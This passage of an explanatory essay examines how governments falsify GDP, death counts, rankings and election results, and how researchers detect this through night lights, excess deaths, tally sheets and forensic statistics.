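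*Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) corrected these faults and combined the old images with those from the better instrument that replaced the original, producing a continuous series from 1992 to 2023. The corrections considerably improved predictions of schooling and household wealth for small areas, where blooming can make an unlit village look lit. They made little difference for whole countries, because many of the errors cancel out in the average.

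So the old faults alone probably did not create the gap between autocracies and democracies. Chiovelli and colleagues did not re-run Martinez's analysis, and adding the ten extra years of data would test it harder than the corrections would. Some countries became more autocratic after 2013. If their reported growth then began to exceed what their lights implied, mainly in public spending, that would strongly support Martinez. The spread of more efficient street lighting would complicate the comparison, since a city can now become dimmer as it gets richer.

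Night lights still can't reliably show whether an individual country has falsified its growth figures. The 2012 paper by Henderson and colleagues that made night lights popular among economists seemed to show that they explained 77% of the variation in GDP within countries over time. Gibson and colleagues found that the share fell to 21% after removing changes common to all countries in a given year. If a country's reported growth looks too high for its lights in one year, its government may be lying, or its people may have switched from factory work to software.

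### Do independent institutions keep the figures honest?

If autocracies exaggerate their GDP because nobody can stop them, a free press and an independent statistics office should reduce the exaggeration. Briviba and colleagues tested this in 195 countries from 2013 to 2019. They predicted each country's GDP from its night lights, treated the difference from official GDP as possible manipulation, and looked for institutions that were associated with a smaller difference.

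Among countries whose GDP was higher than predicted, the gap was smaller in those that were more democratic and in those that traded more. It was larger in decentralised countries, which fits the Great Leap, where officials at every extra level had their own reasons to exaggerate. The researchers found no link with press freedom or with the independence of the statistics office, although their data on independence covered only African countries and they doubted its quality. They describe all their results as correlations.

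The results deserve even less weight because the differences between official and predicted GDP are so large. They range from about −3.5 to 3 on a logarithmic scale, where 3 means that official GDP is 20 times the prediction. No government exaggerates by that much, so most of the differences must come from something other than manipulation.

Country size may confound the study's results. The study compares a country's total GDP with the average brightness of its territory, and a large country has more GDP than a small one with the same average brightness. Large countries also tend to trade a smaller share of what they produce and to have stronger regional governments, so size could account for part of the apparent benefit of trade and the apparent harm of decentralisation. Martinez avoids this problem by looking at changes within countries.

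The measure is crude enough that it could easily miss journalists' effect, so the finding about press freedom is not good evidence that they are useless against false statistics.

*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares the official GDP of Chinese cities with their night lights. One version of the test scores each city by the gap between its two rankings. A city ranked 60th for light and 40th for reported GDP scores 20, a sign of possible exaggeration. Exaggeration tended to be lower when articles with specific GDP figures were disclosed on social media, but articles on the economy without such figures did not show the same pattern. Officials may be more careful when residents can see and challenge an exact number, or cities with honest figures may be more willing to publicise them.

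### Deaths from COVID-19

Governments have a reason to understate deaths in an epidemic. During the pandemic, researchers were able to check the COVID-19 deaths reported by almost every country by comparing them with *excess deaths*, the deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. If a country has 50,000 excess deaths and reports 10,000 from the virus, it has probably left many out, deliberately or by accident.

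Countries often miscounted deaths by accident. Many had few tests, some counted only people who died in hospital, and doctors disagreed about when to attribute an infected person's death to the virus. A fair comparison must therefore adjust for the quality of the health system, the state's general ability to collect data, and the age and health of the population. After such adjustments, autocracies still under-reported deaths more than democracies did.

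A second kind of test checks the daily reports for patterns that real counts rarely produce. According to *Benford's law*, about 30% of the numbers in many naturally occurring datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up figures tend to get these proportions wrong. Briviba and colleagues cite studies in which the case numbers reported by less democratic countries were more likely to fail this test.

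Figures that vary too little are another warning sign. If a region averages 25 deaths a day, chance alone will usually move the count by about five in either direction, so a fortnight in which it stays between 24 and 26 needs an explanation. A careful falsifier can pass both tests by adding realistic variation, and an honest office can fail them, for example if it reports deaths in batches or if an outbreak is too small for Benford's law to apply.

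Excess deaths are also a less independent check than night lights, because the total number of deaths usually comes from the same government that reports COVID-19 deaths. The comparison works when officials alter the politically sensitive COVID-19 count but leave the death register alone. Researchers have to estimate total deaths with a statistical model for countries without complete registers, which include some of the most secretive states.

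### What growth figures reveal about power

Martinez's breakdown of GDP suggests how far to trust figures that satellites can't check, such as the number of political prisoners or the share of public contracts that goes to the president's friends. If autocracies are honest about trade, which foreigners also record, but exaggerate public investment, which only they record, then their figures on political prisoners and contracts are probably less reliable than their growth figures.

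The 35% figure is an average for one statistic and can't be applied to others, because governments have different motives for different numbers. Rulers want people to hear about growth, so they have to publish a figure. They may prefer to publish nothing about their security services, which leaves economists no false figure to correct. Some governments instead make their country look poorer to qualify for aid.

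Still, the inflated part of GDP is closely related to power, because it consists of what the state says it spends and builds. If a ministry reports a road that nobody built, growth looks higher than it was, and somebody may have kept the money. National accounts don't show whether this happened or a statistician simply rounded up the total, but an auditor with access to the contracts could find out.

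Researchers can sometimes use satellite images of lights at night to see how rulers use their power, even though a government may not publish how it divides its money among regions. Hodler and Raschky (2014) followed 38,427 regions in 126 countries from 1992 to 2009 and found that the region where a national leader was born became brighter after he took office and dimmer again after he left. This favouritism was stronger in countries with weak institutions. When Chiovelli and colleagues repeated the analysis with their corrected images, the estimated effect rose from about 4% to about 6%.

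## Can governments influence those who publish rankings and statistics?

A government that cannot falsify a figure itself may still influence the organisation that publishes it. The best-documented case is *Doing Business*, the World Bank's yearly ranking of how easy each country's rules made it to start and run a company. The ranking measured business regulation, not power, but it shows how governments can influence a publisher when they are also its shareholders and paying clients.

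In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale explained to the Bank's board how staff had come to alter the data in two editions of *Doing Business*. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They did not recheck the data, because the Bank's own reviews had already found the improper changes.

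### How China got its old rank back

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. At the time, Kim and the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, were asking member countries for more capital, and China was expected to play a key role. The draft of the 2018 edition then put China 85th. Its score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more.

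On 17 October 2017, a day after the team had approved the report for printing, Kim's aides asked how China would rank if its data included Hong Kong's. Hong Kong ranked fifth, and including it would have lifted China to 70th. Georgieva ruled this out the next day for political reasons. Somebody then suggested scoring China on the better of its two surveyed cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average of both, but the same change would have helped rival countries too.

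So the team's leaders looked for individual answers that they could change with some excuse and with the "least damage" to the rest of the report, and they found three. One concerned a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, which made a higher mark defensible, and no other country had the same law, so no other country's score would change. The three changes raised China's score by almost one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

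The ranking was easy to manipulate in the middle, where countries had very similar scores. Outsiders also had little reason to suspect a country whose rank had not changed.

Machen and colleagues blamed pressure from Kim's aides, and then from Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders. They found no proof that Kim had ordered any improper change, and Kim suggested that his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to raise it. They were careful not to accuse Chinese officials of anything inappropriate. On this account, China's government got what it wanted just by complaining to managers who needed its support, without asking anybody to alter data.

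Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the findings came out, said she fundamentally disagreed with those about her. The Fund's board did its own review, decided the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her. Djankov also denied revising the report and said he had been in London for most of the period, but the Bank's door records showed him in its Washington offices. The dispute is mainly about who gave the orders. The senior director in charge of the research department acknowledged that the team's leaders had made "judgment calls" that pushed the data in a certain direction for geopolitical reasons.

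### Raising Saudi Arabia and lowering Azerbaijan

The 2020 edition listed the countries that had improved most. The draft put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the research department, told the team to get Jordan out of first place, because ranking a country in such economic and social trouble first would make the list look absurd. He sent an employee to Jordan to look for errors, but the employee found none. The team instead raised Saudi Arabia's score by giving it an extra point for its treatment of debts and shortening the estimated time companies needed to comply with a new sales tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team had to change that country's data too, although its rank stayed the same.

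Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the ranking measured, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would bring large gains. Djankov said the request came from two officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it.

Djankov suspected that Azerbaijan's government had pressured the private contributors who supplied the country's data. An audit by the team confirmed the large majority of the country's reforms, but he still had three of them left out. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would hurt Azerbaijan's score. The country lost almost two points and its place on the list. Djankov maintained that he had been right about the reforms and that the new method was more accurate, but if he was wrong, his suspicion of manipulation distorted the ranking.

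The staff had several reasons to go along. Many believed that the orders came from the top of the Bank. Some had short-term contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States if they lost their jobs. Djankov had told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Almost none of the ranking's procedures were written down, so an employee who objected could not point to a rule that Djankov was breaking. Staff took their concerns to the department's management only after Djankov had left.

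The World Bank paused the ranking in 2020. Management ended it in a September 2021 statement, on the day the board released the lawyers' findings.

### A dismissal and an unsigned report

A president has more direct control over a national statistics agency than a foreign government has over the World Bank. Some presidents use this control to falsify figures, as Argentina's government did with inflation. They can also punish the people who produce a figure, or use the agency's reputation to make their own claims more credible.

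In August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau had just reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July, and had cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000. Trump called the report "phony" and "rigged". Boak (2026) notes in *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake' and demands an investigation* that Trump has repeatedly questioned unfavourable data without evidence that the revisions were political. The White House later withdrew his first choice of successor, E.J. Antoni. The dismissal did not change any published figure, but it showed future heads of the bureau that they could lose their job after a weak jobs report.

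The Census Bureau is a clearer case of influence over what an agency publishes. In August 2026 it released the seven-page *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*. The bureau had matched a commercial list of voters with federal records, and reported "with high confidence" that over 128 million of the votes came from citizens and over 24,000 from noncitizens. Trump said the findings proved illegal voting and that the number would "explode" once the bureau had checked another 32 million records.

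Nobody signed the report, which is very unusual for the bureau. According to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), a bureau employee said career civil servants had not done the analysis, and that the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. The woman whose company supplied the voter list told News From The States she provided it to help prevent an undercount of minority voters in the 2030 census.

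The main statistical objection is that a tiny rate of mistaken matches could produce the whole result. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026) works through the arithmetic in *Who Put the Census Bureau in the Propaganda Business?*. The voter list had no Social Security numbers, so the bureau had to match people by details such as name, address and date of birth. An earlier Census study of commercial data found that the most cautious kind of matching linked the wrong people 0.146% of the time. Applied to 128 million records, that gives

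128,000,000 × 0.00146 ≈ 187,000 wrong matches

About one adult in nine is not a citizen. If each wrong match linked a voter to a random adult, about 21,000 voters would look like noncitizens even if they were all citizens. With the study's overall error rate of 0.185%, the number would be 26,000.

Wrong matches are not random, however, because they link people with similar names and addresses, and Wolfers acknowledges that no outsider knows the error rate for this list. His calculation therefore shows only that the bureau could not responsibly publish 24,000 without an error rate, not that the true number is zero.

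Jared Bernstein (2026) makes the same criticism in *The Government Report That Made Me Stop Trusting Our Statistical Agencies*. He quotes John Abowd, a former Census analyst, who thinks the supposed noncitizen voters are much more likely to be data errors. Bernstein was President Biden's chief economic adviser and is not neutral, but the American Statistical Association (2026) also called on the bureau to remove and renounce the report.

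The administration has offered little defence beyond the report itself. The bureau and the White House did not answer NPR's questions. The think tank praised the analysis as a step towards transparency. The report states that the bureau used its established matching system, that the analysts never saw names, and that a law on crime statistics authorises the work. House Oversight Democrats (2026) reply that this law covers only information collected through the census every ten years.

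The bureau also checked its voter list against official turnout and found that the list covered 91.7% of the ballots cast. This is a reasonable test of whether the list is complete, but it can't detect a voter matched to the wrong immigration record. The list has about 147 million voters, so only about 19 million should remain after the first 128 million, yet 32 million records are still to come. The other 13 million seem to be ballots with no matching voter on the list.

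Even if all 24,000 cases were real, they could not have changed the result. The bureau reported 1,100 cases in Arizona, which Biden won by about 10,000 votes, 400 in Georgia, which he won by about 12,000, and 500 in Wisconsin, which he won by about 21,000.

The labour bureau kept its independence when the Census Bureau did not. Wolfers, in *Why the BLS Guardrails Held — and the Census Bureau's Failed* (2026), suggests that the labour bureau may have had a supportive senator on the relevant committee, or that its monthly figures attract more attention than most of the Census Bureau's work.

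### What a false accusation does

On 25 November 2026, three weeks after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3% a year. The next day, Trump called the first figure "FAKE", described it as a deliberate error, and demanded an investigation.

He offered no evidence, and Hanson (2026), in *Trump calls GDP "fake." His White House called it a surge*, found that the bureau's records contradicted him. The bureau had announced the date of the revision by February, and much of the information behind it did not exist before the election. The 0.9-point revision was large, since first revisions average 0.5 percentage points in either direction, but the bureau had made a larger one in early 2009, when it revised a 3.8% fall to a 6.2% fall. Five days before the vote, the White House itself had celebrated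 the 3.4% figure as the strongest growth in a year.

An accusation like this can weaken an indicator even if every number is honest. Suppose that a strong and a weak economy are equally likely, and that official figures identify which it is 90% of the time. A voter who trusts the figures and sees a weak one will be 90% sure that the economy is weak. Now suppose the president persuades her that there is a 50% chance that officials are rigging the figures to look weak whatever happens. She would then expect a weak figure 95% of the time in a weak economy and 55% of the time in a strong one. After seeing one, she is only

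0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 63%

sure that the economy is weak. A strong figure would still convince her as much as before, because nobody rigging the numbers to look weak would have published it. The accusation therefore makes her discount only the news that hurts the president. He needs no accomplice in the agency to achieve this, and there is no altered spreadsheet for anybody to find.

His opponents may discount figures that favor him. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already questioned changes to the same bureau's inflation methods in August, and after the Census report Bernstein wrote that he no longer felt confident in denying that the administration could manipulate growth, inflation or unemployment figures. He had no evidence that it had done so, but the bad report had damaged trust in agencies that had no part in it.

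Distrust can also make the data worse. Amy O'Hara, who used to run the Census Bureau's research centre for administrative records, told NPR that the 2030 census needs everybody in the country to take part. If people who distrust the bureau refuse to fill in the form, the count will be less accurate.

### Counted facts or expert ratings?

One response is to rely on facts that anybody can count. Andrew Little and Anne Meng tried this in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). Average expert ratings of democracy had been falling for about a decade, but more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections and by how much, showed little global decline. Little and Meng's simulations suggested that the simplest explanation was a change in the experts, who may have become more pessimistic as they read more about threats to democracy. But Little and Meng could not rule out a real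 decline that happened almost entirely in ways that take judgement to detect.

Researchers from V-Dem, the project that produces many of these ratings, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen and colleagues, 2024). They argued that counts cover only part of what democracy means and miss subtler methods of weakening it. For example, a government can get a friend to buy a newspaper instead of closing it, which doesn't change the number of closed newspapers or jailed journalists. The researchers also disputed that growing bias explains the fall in ratings.

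Little and Meng reasonably answer that leaders weaken courts and newspapers to stay in power, so if many were succeeding, fewer should be losing elections. But the rate of defeat could also stay steady while elections become less fair. Suppose governments used to win 70% of elections, and would now win only 55% of fair ones because voters are angrier. If unfair methods bring them back up to 70%, the rate doesn't change. The evidence from disappearances makes this more than a theoretical possibility, since governments changed their methods once outsiders were counting bodies.

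Expert ratings have a different weakness, because more experts do not remove an error that they all share. If s² is the variance of the shared error, e² the variance of each expert's own error, and n the number of experts, the variance of the error in their average is

s² + e²/n

If s² and e² both equal 1, increasing the number of experts from one to five reduces it from 2 to 1.2, but even a million experts cannot bring it below 1.

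The government being measured can generally distort counts more easily than expert ratings, because it can change the events being counted and often employs the people who count them. It has less control over the judgement of many anonymous experts, some of them abroad. Ratings are easier to distort for the publisher and for anyone who can put pressure on the publisher. When the *Doing Business* team needed a better score for China, one of the answers it changed was to a legal question on which experts disagreed, because nobody could prove the new answer wrong.

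## How do rigged elections pass as real ones, and how are they exposed?

A government that wants to win an election often appoints the people who count the votes. Many rulers hold elections even though they control the courts and the police and could do without a vote. *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) argues that they do this because a victory helps them pass as the people's choice at home and protects the aid and diplomatic support that some foreign governments give only to countries with acceptable elections. Rulers lose much of this benefit if everybody can see that they could not have lost, so they have to hide their control over the result.

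### Before, during and after the vote

Russian authorities controlled every stage of the regional and local elections of September 2024. Kondraciuk and Schiffer report in *Undermining Institutions* that the law barred "foreign agents", in practice opponents of the government, from standing as candidates or observing the vote. Limits on spending before registration made it harder for candidates without official backing to collect the signatures they needed. Most of the parties that ran against the governing party, United Russia, were a managed opposition.

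The independent Russian monitoring group Golos reported that the authorities tracked whether public employees took part during the vote. Golos also found ballot stuffing and altered results in several regions. Around 946,000 people chose to vote online, through a system that outsiders could not check. The election commission brought in foreign guests who praised the process to Russian media.

Different ways of rigging an election leave different evidence. Statistical tests of the results can catch only tampering with ballots or totals. If a popular opponent is kept off the ballot, the ruler can win an honest count, and the tests will find nothing wrong. To detect other kinds of rigging, someone has to follow the registration of candidates and the campaign, which is part of the work of election observers.

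### Observers who approve of everything

A government that bans foreign observers looks as if it has something to hide, and one that admits only serious observers risks a damning report. Debre and Morgenbesser describe a way to avoid both problems, which they call mock compliance. The government invites "shadow" observers, who resemble professional ones but approve flawed elections. The elections they study, in Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt, were clearly flawed. A ranking they cite put Cambodia's and Zimbabwe's fifth and sixth worst of 73 held that year, and Egypt's thirteenth worst of 127.

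By 2020, according to research that Özkaraca and Pratt cite, such groups observed about as many elections as reputable groups did. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found that Belarus's 2010 election failed to meet its standards. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of post-Soviet countries, called it legitimate.

Özkaraca and Pratt tested whom this kind of contradiction persuades. About 1,000 Kenyan citizens and 200 current and former American foreign policy officials considered an imaginary disputed election in Kenya. A critical observer report lowered both groups' opinion of the election. The government replied by either attacking the observers or citing friendlier ones. Both replies partly restored the Americans' opinion, but neither improved the Kenyans'. Only attacking the observers provoked a backlash in the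 policies the Americans recommended. So approving observers may be most useful for influencing foreign officials, who know less about the country but help decide whether it gets aid.

Some of the guests run elections in their own countries, which makes their praise sound expert. *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers*, published by the European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE) in June 2026, identifies 29 current or former election officials who joined politically biased missions to Russia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Georgia between March 2024 and October 2025. In April 2026, a conference in Moscow set up a permanent association of such experts. Its organisers said more than 150 people from 60 countries attended.

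EPDE cautions that a name on its list does not show that the official's institution approved the trip. It can also be hard to verify what the guests said. In September 2024, Russia's election commission invited six officials from Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and South Africa, and Russian outlets quoted one of them calling the process "transparent and objective". Kondraciuk and Schiffer found no mention of the visit outside Russian sources.

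A more serious problem with EPDE's definition is that it would count an honest observer as fake for disagreeing with the OSCE. Meeting any one of several criteria makes somebody a fake observer, and one criterion is failing to denounce an election that the OSCE or independent domestic observers found undemocratic. But reputable observers can be wrong. The Organization of American States alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's 2019 vote count, and its allegations contributed to the removal of President Evo Morales. Later analyses questioned whether those allegations were reliable.

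E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion* makes a related criticism of research that simply contrasts professional OSCE observers with biased CIS ones. Its author, who observed an election in Kazakhstan for the OSCE without speaking Kazakh or Russian, thinks the CIS gains support partly because some complaints about Western observers are fair.

The same author's comparison of 16 OSCE and CIS statements from 2010 to 2023 still found large differences in substance. The CIS was more likely to praise officials for keeping to the electoral timetable and much less likely to discuss basic freedoms. It also judges elections by national law first and international standards second. If national law bars the main opponent from running, observers who take this approach may find little to criticise.

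Someone judging an election can learn more from what an observer mission examined than from which organisation sent it. Television viewers rarely learn what a mission examined. One OSCE observer recalled a president who met four observer groups and then said on camera that all but one were quite satisfied.

### Turnout and the winner's share

Ballot stuffing raises both turnout and the favored party's share of the vote. Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 500 vote and 250 choose the governing party. Turnout and the party's share are both 50%. If officials add 200 ballots for the party, turnout rises to 70% and the party's share to 64% (450 of 700 votes). If they add 400 instead, turnout rises to 90% and the share to 72%.

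Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, looked for this pattern in 11 countries. They plotted each local unit, such as a polling station or small district, by its turnout and the winner's share. In most countries the points formed one fairly compact cloud. In Russia and Uganda the cloud stretched towards high turnout and high support, and a second cluster appeared where both were close to 100%.

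To estimate how widespread the fraud was, the researchers simulated elections. The program gave each unit an honest turnout and level of support for the winner, drawn from bell curves fitted to the real results. It then randomly assigned some units *incremental fraud*, in which the winner gains some ballots from non-voters and opponents, and others *extreme fraud*, in which the winner gains almost all of them. The researchers tried many combinations of the two kinds of fraud and kept the one that came closest to the real results.

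The closest match to the results of Russia's 2011 parliamentary election had incremental fraud in 64% of units and extreme fraud in about 3%. The figures were 39% and 2% for Russia's 2012 presidential election, 49% and 1% for Uganda, and both zero for Switzerland. These percentages are shares of units, not of votes, and they depend on the assumption that honest results would follow a bell curve.

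When turnout is plotted against the winner's share of the vote, honest elections can also produce two clusters or a stretched cloud. In Canada, the winning Conservatives got 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and over 40% in most other provinces, which produced two clusters with similar turnout. In Finland, a party's successful campaign to get its supporters to the polls stretched the cloud. A stretched cloud is therefore fairly weak evidence of fraud by itself. A cluster near 100% turnout and 100% of the vote is much harder to explain innocently. In Russia in 2011, United Russia received every vote in roughly 3,000 electoral units with nearly full turnout.

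*Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) found a pattern consistent with ballot stuffing in Turkey. The pattern was statistically significant but weaker than in Russia, and a difference in how well the two sides mobilised their voters could explain a weak pattern more easily than a strong one.

### Too many round percentages

People who invent results tend to choose round numbers. *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2014) examined seven Russian national elections from 2000 to 2012, each with about 95,000 polling stations. It counted the stations where turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number.

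By chance, turnout should fall that close to a whole number about one time in ten, and so should the winner's share. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

Suppose 90,000 stations remain after removing very small and unusual ones. About 17,100 should have a round percentage, and that number would typically vary by only about 120 by chance. An excess of 1,000 would be more than eight times that.

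Kobak and colleagues simulated each election 10,000 times with the real station sizes. They did this instead of relying on the simple 19% figure because small stations can produce round percentages by chance. At a station with exactly 100 voters, for example, every possible turnout is a whole-number percentage. From 2004 on, no simulation produced as many round percentages as the official results. In most of those elections, around 1,000 more stations reported round percentages than expected, and in 2008 almost 2,000 more did. There was no significant excess in 2000 or 2003.

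Tired but honest officials who rounded their numbers would round the ballot counts, not the percentages. At a station with 974 registered voters, reaching 70% turnout takes 682 ballots, which is not a round number. The forms filled in at Russian stations did not include percentages. Someone who expected superiors to judge the station by its percentage could have picked an attractive one and then calculated the ballots needed to reach it. Kobak and colleagues also found no excess at half percentages such as 70.5%, and none at whole percentages in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland.

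Most of the excess came from 15 regions with about 30% of Russia's voters. When the researchers removed these regions from the data, the cluster near 100% turnout and support also disappeared, so two different tests identified the same places. This suggests that regional authorities encouraged the practice, perhaps to show loyalty to Moscow. The Russian government maintains that the results were genuine.

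The test cannot show how many votes were false, because officials can 
forge a percentage that isn't a whole number, such as 83.4%, and a station with a forged total may also have many real votes. The test also works best when forgers don't know about it.

### Why digit tests are weaker

Tests based on Benford's law, which predicts how often each first digit should appear, can easily make honest counts look fraudulent. Suppose every polling station in a district has between 600 and 780 voters and a party wins about half the votes at each. Nearly all its vote counts will begin with 3, though Benford's law predicts that only about 12% should. Other tests look at last digits, where too many zeros may suggest that someone invented the counts, but tired officials who round their counts also produce extra zeros. Klimek and colleagues mainly object that nobody has firmly established which digits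 a fair election should produce.

A forger can also pass these tests. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, points out that voting machines could move a plausible share of one candidate's votes to another without creating suspicious patterns in the digits or the geography. Because the forger starts with real results, the altered ones keep their natural irregularity. AI could make convincing false data easier to generate.

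Using several tests together makes evasion harder. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) compared statistical results with recorded evidence from every polling station in Russian municipal elections. The two mostly agreed, but it sometimes took more than one test to fully reveal fraud that the forgers had tried to disguise. The study also used observers' records of the order in which ballots were counted, because stuffed ballots may come out of the box in a wad, which the final totals cannot show.

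### What happened next door to the observers in Ghana

Observers can prevent fraud as well as report it, unless the people responsible move it elsewhere. Ichino and Schündeln tested this in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, which studied voter registration for Ghana's 2008 election. A party that wants its supporters to vote twice first needs extra names on the register, or turnout will look suspiciously high. Ghana's electoral commission expected 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million, although some were people who had lost their cards and registered again by mistake.

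The researchers worked with a coalition of Ghanaian observer groups. They grouped constituencies by how the two main parties had performed in 2004, then randomly chose 13 to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they randomly picked about a quarter of the electoral areas (subdivisions of a constituency) for unannounced visits. Choosing at random twice let them measure what happened both where observers went and nearby.

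From 2004 to 2008, the number of registered voters grew by an average of 26% in the 868 areas studied. In constituencies with observers, growth was about 3.5 percentage points lower in areas assigned an observer than in areas without one. But assigning an observer to one area raised growth by about 2.7 points in other areas within five kilometres. Parties were already driving people to registration centres, so they could take them to another centre nearby instead. A simpler analysis that ignored neighbouring areas found no clear effect of observers.

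The explanation does not seem to be that observers made officials stricter. About 60% of officials who said observers had visited their centre also said it had asked people for identification, compared with 56% where no observers had come. Stricter officials would not explain the extra registrations nearby either.

Observers still seem to have reduced registrations overall, by an estimated 4,600 in the 13 constituencies. Ichino and Schündeln calculate that the same programme across Ghana might have prevented 87,000 registrations, but they warn that their constituencies were not a representative sample. The winning margin in that year's presidential run-off was fewer than 50,000 votes.

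*Electoral fraud or violence* describes a later experiment, during Ghana's 2012 election, in which observers reduced both fraud and violence at the polling stations they watched. According to EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, parties moved a modest amount of fraud to other stations overall, and in competitive districts observers even deterred fraud at stations they did not visit. In party strongholds, however, parties moved a great deal of fraud to unobserved stations, perhaps because they had better local networks there. An observer's accurate report of a clean station in a stronghold can therefore give a misleading picture of the district.

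### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, outsiders could check the official result against copies of the original counts. Voters there choose a candidate on a touchscreen, check a printed slip and put it in a box. When voting ends, each machine prints a tally sheet with its totals before sending them to the electoral council, and party witnesses have a right to a copy. Poll workers must then open about half of the boxes and count the slips by hand in front of the witnesses, though a Venezuelan journalist told Kronick that they probably open closer to 30%. A false official total will not match the tally sheets, and tally sheets from rigged machines will not match the slips.

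Hugo Chávez, who was concentrating power in the presidency, introduced the first version of this system in 2004. According to Kronick, Chávez did so because he had a real majority and wanted to be able to prove it. The system later helped his successor, Nicolás Maduro, who won by 1.5 percentage points in 2013. His opponent alleged fraud, but a hand count of the paper slips matched the machines' totals almost exactly. In 2017, opposition witnesses' tally sheets exposed false results in the election for governor of Bolívar state.

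On election night in July 2024, the electoral council announced that Maduro had 51.2% of the vote and Edmundo González 44.2%, with 80% of tally sheets counted. It blamed a cyberattack for delays and published no results for individual machines. Caracas Chronicles' *What are the Chances that Maduro Actually Won?* (2024) noted that the announced vote totals gave these percentages almost exactly, with only zeros after the first decimal place. With about 10 million votes, each tenth of a percentage point is 10,000 votes, so one candidate's total would match an exact tenth by chance about once in 10,000 elections, and two candidates' totals would both do so about once in 100 million. Somebody evidently calculated the votes from the percentages. This could have been a careless way to fill in a bulletin, and it does not prove the percentages were false.

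The witnesses' copies are much stronger evidence. Volunteers organised by González's campaign collected and scanned them, and the campaign put them online within two days. The official figures below come from the council's second bulletin, as reported in *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024) by MOE, a Colombian observer group. The campaign's figures come from Kronick.

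| | Official bulletin, 2 August | Witnesses' copies |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 96.87% of tally sheets | 82.8% of machines |
| Votes for Maduro | 6,408,844 | 3,316,142 |
| Votes for González | 5,326,104 | 7,303,480 |

The missing tally sheets can't explain the difference, because González has nearly 2 million more votes on the available sheets alone than in the official count. Even if every registered voter at the machines with missing sheets had voted for Maduro, González would have won by about five percentage points.

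AP decoded almost 24,000 of the opposition's images of Venezuelan tally sheets and got totals similar to the campaign's. This shows that the campaign added up the sheets correctly, but it doesn't rule out forgery. *Machine Learning to Verify Maduro's Loss* (Caracas Chronicles, 2024) reports that UN experts checked a sample and found the security features of genuine tally sheets.

Kronick's main argument is that the government's side also had the evidence. Maduro's witnesses could keep copies of the same sheets, and the government held the forms from the hand counts. If the opposition had forged its copies, any of thousands of government supporters could have produced a sheet with different numbers, but Kronick found no credible case of this. To rig the machines themselves, the opposition would have had to hack or recruit a company chosen by the electoral council, and the hand counts should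 then have exposed the fraud.

The government's main defence is an August 2024 ruling by Venezuela's Supreme Court. The court said its experts had found that the council's bulletins matched the machines' tally sheets, and it ordered the council to publish the results. Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026) reported that, two years after the election, the council still had not published the results for each machine. The Carter Center, an American organisation that the government had invited to observe the election, said it could not verify the declared result. Jennie Lincoln, who led its mission, later told Chamorro in the interview *The records confirm that Edmundo Gonzalez obtained 70% of the votes* that there was no evidence of a cyberattack.

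Exposing the false result did not put González in office. Venezuelans protested in the streets, and at least 25 people died and more than 2,000 were detained, according to official figures. In October 2026 the opposition leader María Corina Machado, who had just returned to Venezuela, called for new elections and promised to bring back the tally sheets, which Panama had been keeping safe, France 24 reported.

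## How can one tell a real overseer from one that exists for show?

In 2024, Venezuela's electoral council and supreme court both endorsed an election result that the tally sheets contradicted. An outsider could not have learned whether they were real overseers just by confirming that they existed. Five questions come closer to showing whether an overseer can restrain anyone: who appoints it, who can remove it, who funds it, what it can see without permission, and what it can stop.

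Appointment, removal and money affect whether an overseer's members dare to object, while access to information and the power to stop things affect whether their objections make any difference. Failing just one of these tests can make an overseer useless. For example, judges with jobs for life and the power to halt any contract can't restrain a minister who chooses which contracts they see. But an auditor who can't stop anything may still be a real overseer if she can see everything and report it to people who can act.

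Foreign aid can reward courts and commissions that exist for show, just as it rewards the staged elections that Cottiero (2024) describes in *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*.

### Legislatures that never vote no

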